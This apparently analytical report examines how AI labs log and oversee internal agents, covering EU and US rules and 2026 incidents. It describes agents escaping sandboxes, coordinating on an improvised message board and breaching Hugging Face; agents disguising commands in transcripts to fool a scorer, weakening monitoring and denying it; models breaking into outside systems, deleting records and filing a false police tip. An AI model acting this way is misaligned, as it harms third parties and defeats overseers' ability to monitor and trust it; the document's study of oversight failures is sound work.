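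OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable.

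Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as a finding, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories, which may include why someone ignored an alert.

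In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. That seems right, because employees don't normally need the company to choose whom they may talk to.

Assessors may also lack independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. An assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Apollo has a commercial interest too, since it is building a monitoring product called Watcher, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. It has tested the classifier in Claude Code for Anthropic. This experience helps it judge monitors, but it could gain from finding that a developer's own monitors are inadequate. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra wants, would let other people check the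 assessors' judgement.

### The EU AI Act

The laws that require logs and human oversight of AI mostly concern products on the market and decisions about people. Many of them don't apply to an agent that works only inside a research facility.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties of this kind on "high-risk" systems:

- Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
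- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias.
- Article 19 makes the provider, usually the company that developed the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

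An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

If the Toronto laboratory were in Munich, its agent would probably not be high-risk, because Annex III doesn't cover the choice of chemical experiments. The annex does cover systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so a program that used agent logs to rate the chemists might be high-risk and could be subject to stricter record-keeping rules than the agent.

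The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt too, and that exemption would cover most agents on classified networks.

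The research exemptions have limits. A laboratory that buys a general-purpose coding agent isn't using a system developed solely for science. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so keeping an agent inside the company doesn't exempt it. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in the EU would probably have to meet the high-risk duties once they apply, but probably wouldn't if the model only wrote research code.

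### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

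The developer must explain in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The law also doesn't prescribe a format for agent logs. A university laboratory that rents a model has no duties under these provisions, even if its agent controls dangerous equipment.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

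As of May 2026, no federal framework required independent assessment of the risks from internal use, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* by Secure AI Now, which campaigns for Congress to make such assessments mandatory. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

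This guidance suits an AI developer's internal research systems better than any of the laws do. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes during model tests. The guidance recommends giving agents only the access they need, routing network traffic through a monitored gateway, and writing down each task's scope and restrictions. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration errors.

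The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action isn't uninstructed if the operator directed it or an attacker planted the instruction, for example in a web page the agent read. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* treats the question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

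An investigator needs the full transcript, including the text the tools returned, to find out whether a planted instruction caused an action. The definition therefore gives operators a reason to keep complete transcripts, even though the guidance is voluntary.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the later stages. Operators should test their monitors by having people and AI systems attack them, and should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights and the environment as far as an investigation needs them. Before agents restart, someone should confirm that the monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. Rein (2026) similarly argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat the tools that record and display agents' activity as critical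 to security.

The agencies also recommend outside auditors and ask organisations to share information on incidents and near-misses with the government. Sharing is voluntary unless another law requires a report.

A chemistry laboratory with one commercial agent isn't the main audience, although the agencies say some practices may apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The laboratory may get more from NIST's next steps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change for AI. This could lead NIST to update its guide to managing computer logs, whose current edition dates from 2006.

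## What did the records reveal in the incidents of 2026?

By the time the three agencies published their guidance in October, OpenAI and Anthropic had spent months reconstructing what their agents had done, mostly from records that nobody had read when they were made.

Oversight can fail at four points. A facility may not record an action, or it may record the action without any person or program reading the record. A reader may also misunderstand the record, or understand it and still do nothing. A facility needs to know which of these happened, because fixing the wrong one helps little. Better logs would hardly have helped OpenAI in early July, for example, because its staff had already found and investigated several warning signs.

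The delays in the table run from the first known event to its discovery.

| Case | What records existed | Was anyone or anything reading them? | Who noticed first | How long it took | What stayed unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Transcripts with reasoning, agents' messages, security telemetry, Hugging Face's own logs | Security tools were, but misalignment monitors weren't running | Hugging Face noticed the attack; OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warning signs | 12 days from the agents' first internet access to OpenAI's discovery | The content of some messages; why many agents stopped at the same time |
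| OpenAI training run, September | Transcripts and telemetry | Yes, monitors were | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes, and 3 more until a person began the review | How many similar events the monitors miss |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | One to three months | Which kind of failure caused the delay |
| Three incidents in Anthropic's evaluations, from April | Transcripts with reasoning | Not in real time | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | What the models believed |
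| A fourth incident in Anthropic's evaluations, January | Transcripts | Not in real time, and the first search missed them | Anthropic, while it collected transcripts for METR | More than six months | Why the model acted as it did |
| False police tip, July | The submitted form and the agent's instructions | A police spam filter processed the form | Anthropic | 72 days | Why the filter classed the tip as spam |

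### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, in an environment without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

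OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the events back to the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service they all used to get software packages. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the service gradually became a message board. On 26 May, agents reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around then.

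A security tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. The next day, responders found that it had been taken over at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

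OpenAI therefore had records of all three warnings, and people had looked at them. In June, the failure was mainly that responders knew roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. In July, the failure was in interpreting the records. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't yet know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information hadn't reached the leaders. They correctly treated the compromised service as a security flaw to repair, but they let the agents that had exploited it go back to work.

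Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. This is more accurate than thezvi's claim, made in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* before the technical report came out, that "OpenAI just didn't look." The claim is fair about the missing misalignment monitors, but the security team looked at least twice. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

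### How two companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face detected the attack from its own records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but couldn't tell which model it used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and notified law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its logs showed what happened on its servers, but not who had started the agents or why.

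Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual account activity on its package service. It came from agents in an evaluation unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

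Neither company could have identified whose agents were responsible so confidently on its own. OpenAI had the stolen credentials but didn't know how they related to the attack, and Hugging Face knew of the attack but not whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI was lucky that unrelated agents set off an alert when they did, although Hugging Face would probably have followed up the server name eventually.

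OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Under the 30-minute limit OpenAI has since set for dismissing serious alerts, the runs would have stopped around 12:35, about two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes someone would have classed the alert as serious, which the staff on call in June did not do.

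### What the agents' messages added

OpenAI's security records could show that agents had broken into Hugging Face. To find out why, investigators needed the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

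Many of those agents were supposed to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited, which made their tasks impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The difference is large enough to make impossible tasks a convincing part of the explanation, though an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible.

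The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for stolen answers. According to METR, however, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained its flag in the intended way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and this search led to the attack. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

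METR's explanation seems better because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. The false belief that explains their behaviour appears only in what they wrote, so an auditor with only the action log would probably have sided with OpenAI. The agents downloaded private files belonging to another security test, which looks like stealing answers.

The usual doubts about chains of thought apply here, but the messages are somewhat stronger evidence because other agents acted on them. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%, but the assignments clearly affected what other agents did. They don't show that all 700 attackers had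 the same motive, since some may have joined simply because another agent gave them a job.

### How complete and reliable the records were

The agents' fear of the scorer also led them to try to falsify their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were inaccurate in places because an agent had disguised which command it ran. All the cases METR saw were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive.

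These findings are hard to reconcile fully. OpenAI may mean that nobody altered the stored logs, while METR may mean that some entries were misleading from the start. A tamper-evident log would protect against alteration but not against misleading entries. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it couldn't address the difference. In either case, telemetry could show which command actually ran. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents doing routine coding had weakened its monitoring, and that one of them denied it.

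METR's records also had gaps. Agents used several smaller message boards, and the researchers' data lacked a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Because the researchers were allowed to return for a third visit, they received a more complete set of transcripts, which OpenAI supplied after METR had pointed out gaps in its second draft report.

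The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI provided free computing credits, of which METR estimates it used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to experiments. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. Readers who doubt METR's account of the motive can check only a small part of the evidence.

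METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response. The account of the warnings in May, June and early July comes from OpenAI alone. It is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has confirmed that there were only three warnings.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It would also examine whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Six days were enough to establish what most of the agents did on the message board, but not to answer those questions.

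### OpenAI's replay of the incident

In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It gave more detail in October. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran its expanded, layered monitors on the recorded activity from July. In that test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point when the breach originally occurred.

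The 30 minutes probably aren't counted from the agents' first contact with the internet. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows that agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier was 22:38 on 9 July, which fits the report's account of agents leaving their sandbox that day. But agents had first reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before the breach. If the replay did start with the events of 9 July, agents would have had internet access for more than a day, and perhaps nearly two, before the alert. The alert would still have left the security team enough time to prevent the attack.

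A replay is weaker evidence than a live test, partly because OpenAI knew what was in the recording. It expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and says hindsight has made it better at finding this type of behaviour. The monitors may catch a case their designers have studied and still miss one that looks different. An outside tester would avoid this problem by choosing the misconduct and keeping it secret from the people who run the monitors.

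The result also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would have produced. An alert within 30 minutes would be much less impressive if the monitors also raised one in every ten ordinary evaluations. To measure this, OpenAI would have to run the monitors on a large amount of harmless activity and publish the results along with the replay.

The replay's greatest limitation is that nobody had to respond to the alert. In June, people investigated a real alert and let the evaluation continue. A replay can't show whether they would have decided differently in July. The result also depends on the transcripts reaching the monitors without delay, although OpenAI's earlier monitoring had missed some of the traffic it was supposed to cover. Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has been published.

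OpenAI similarly reports that the automatic reviewer in its product Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. This suggests that the company already had a useful safeguard but ran the evaluations without it. As evidence of future performance, the result has the same weaknesses as the replay.

### The training run in September

The September case is better evidence because the monitors were working during a real incident. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation.

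In July, the alert that led to the discovery came more than 11 days after the agents first accessed the internet, and that alert was about something else. In September, a program read the records and classified the event correctly, and people acted on the alert. The replay could test only some of these steps.

However, these figures also come from OpenAI, and they describe one success. The company knows about the September breach because its monitors caught it. Any breaches they missed that month wouldn't appear in its account, so the case can't be used to estimate how often the monitors work. The breach also happened two months after a very public failure, when staff were presumably more alert than they will be after a quiet year.

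### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day after seeing the first suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500.

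The Anthropic incidents are the clearest case of a failure to read the logs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had recorded them in detail, including the models' reasoning, but neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, was reading the logs in real time. Once Anthropic looked, it took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its account, and neither had detected the break-in. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, which the registry's automatic security checks removed after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed and run it. The removal limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the upload only through its own search.

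The July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* attributes the omission to the first review, which relied on an AI agent's search to identify relevant transcripts. Anthropic says it chose this method to disclose the incidents quickly. The choice is understandable, since the affected organisations needed to know, but it made the first public count wrong.

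Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the three original incidents, although the transcripts stayed the same. On 30 July, it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. By September, the company considered the models' actions misaligned and had withdrawn its earlier claims about what the models had believed.

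One of Anthropic's July conclusions failed because it relied on a single transcript, which accurately recorded what a model did once but was a poor guide to what it would usually do. The most recent of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, and Anthropic took this as grounds for "cautious optimism". When researchers later reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

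The September assessment also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows but did not mention any deletion. A company's first account of an incident may therefore be incomplete even about actions, which are usually easier to establish than motives.

### The false police tip and the Medicare portal

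On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m. local time, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic published its report two days later.

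Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another nine to notify the police, even though it had already found the record and understood it when those nine days began. The police called the overall delay unacceptable. Anthropic had stopped the test and added another check for future ones, but the police could have used an earlier warning to look for other false tips.

A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching investigators. Officials haven't explained why the filter classed the message as spam, so it isn't clear whether it would stop another such tip. Like the package registry's checks, the filter limited the harm without anyone recognising that an AI agent was involved.

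The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's description of the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that compared each action with this list could easily have let the tip through, depending on what counted as "destructive". Real-time review would have helped only if the reviewer had considered whether the action was acceptable, not just whether the list prohibited it.

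An incident involving an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, happened in June and came to light in August, one to three months later depending on the exact days. The delay could have occurred because there was no log, because nobody read the log, or because someone misunderstood or ignored an alert, so the dates alone don't show what needs fixing.

### What the searches of old records cost and found

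After the January incident came to light, Anthropic widened its search from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Reviewing the transcripts in two stages kept the cost manageable. If a review by Claude cost ten cents per transcript (an invented figure), reviewing the 9.2 million selected by the first scan would cost $920,000, and reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million. But the first scan might have missed an agent that damaged an internal system without contacting the internet, so the result doesn't rule out that kind of misconduct.

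The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). The false police tip came to light later. It was much less serious than the break-ins, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but it shows that the company's records from that summer still held something to find.

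OpenAI's technical report describes the company's own search, which costs more than $500,000 a day and reviews the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of earlier runs. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings during the training that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. In some cases the agents were rewarded for the result, which made the behaviour more likely to recur.

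These trends were present in OpenAI's records before the July evaluations began, but the company's monitoring, which then covered mainly internal coding, didn't pick them up. Finding them at the time would have been harder, because the OpenAI researchers who later searched the records knew much better what to look for. But a monitor that tracked only how often agents tried to get around restrictions might have revealed the rise, even if no one had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

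These searches were possible only because the companies had kept the transcripts. The January incident was more than six months old when Anthropic found it. If Anthropic had kept its records for only six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act will set for high-risk systems, it might already have deleted the evidence.
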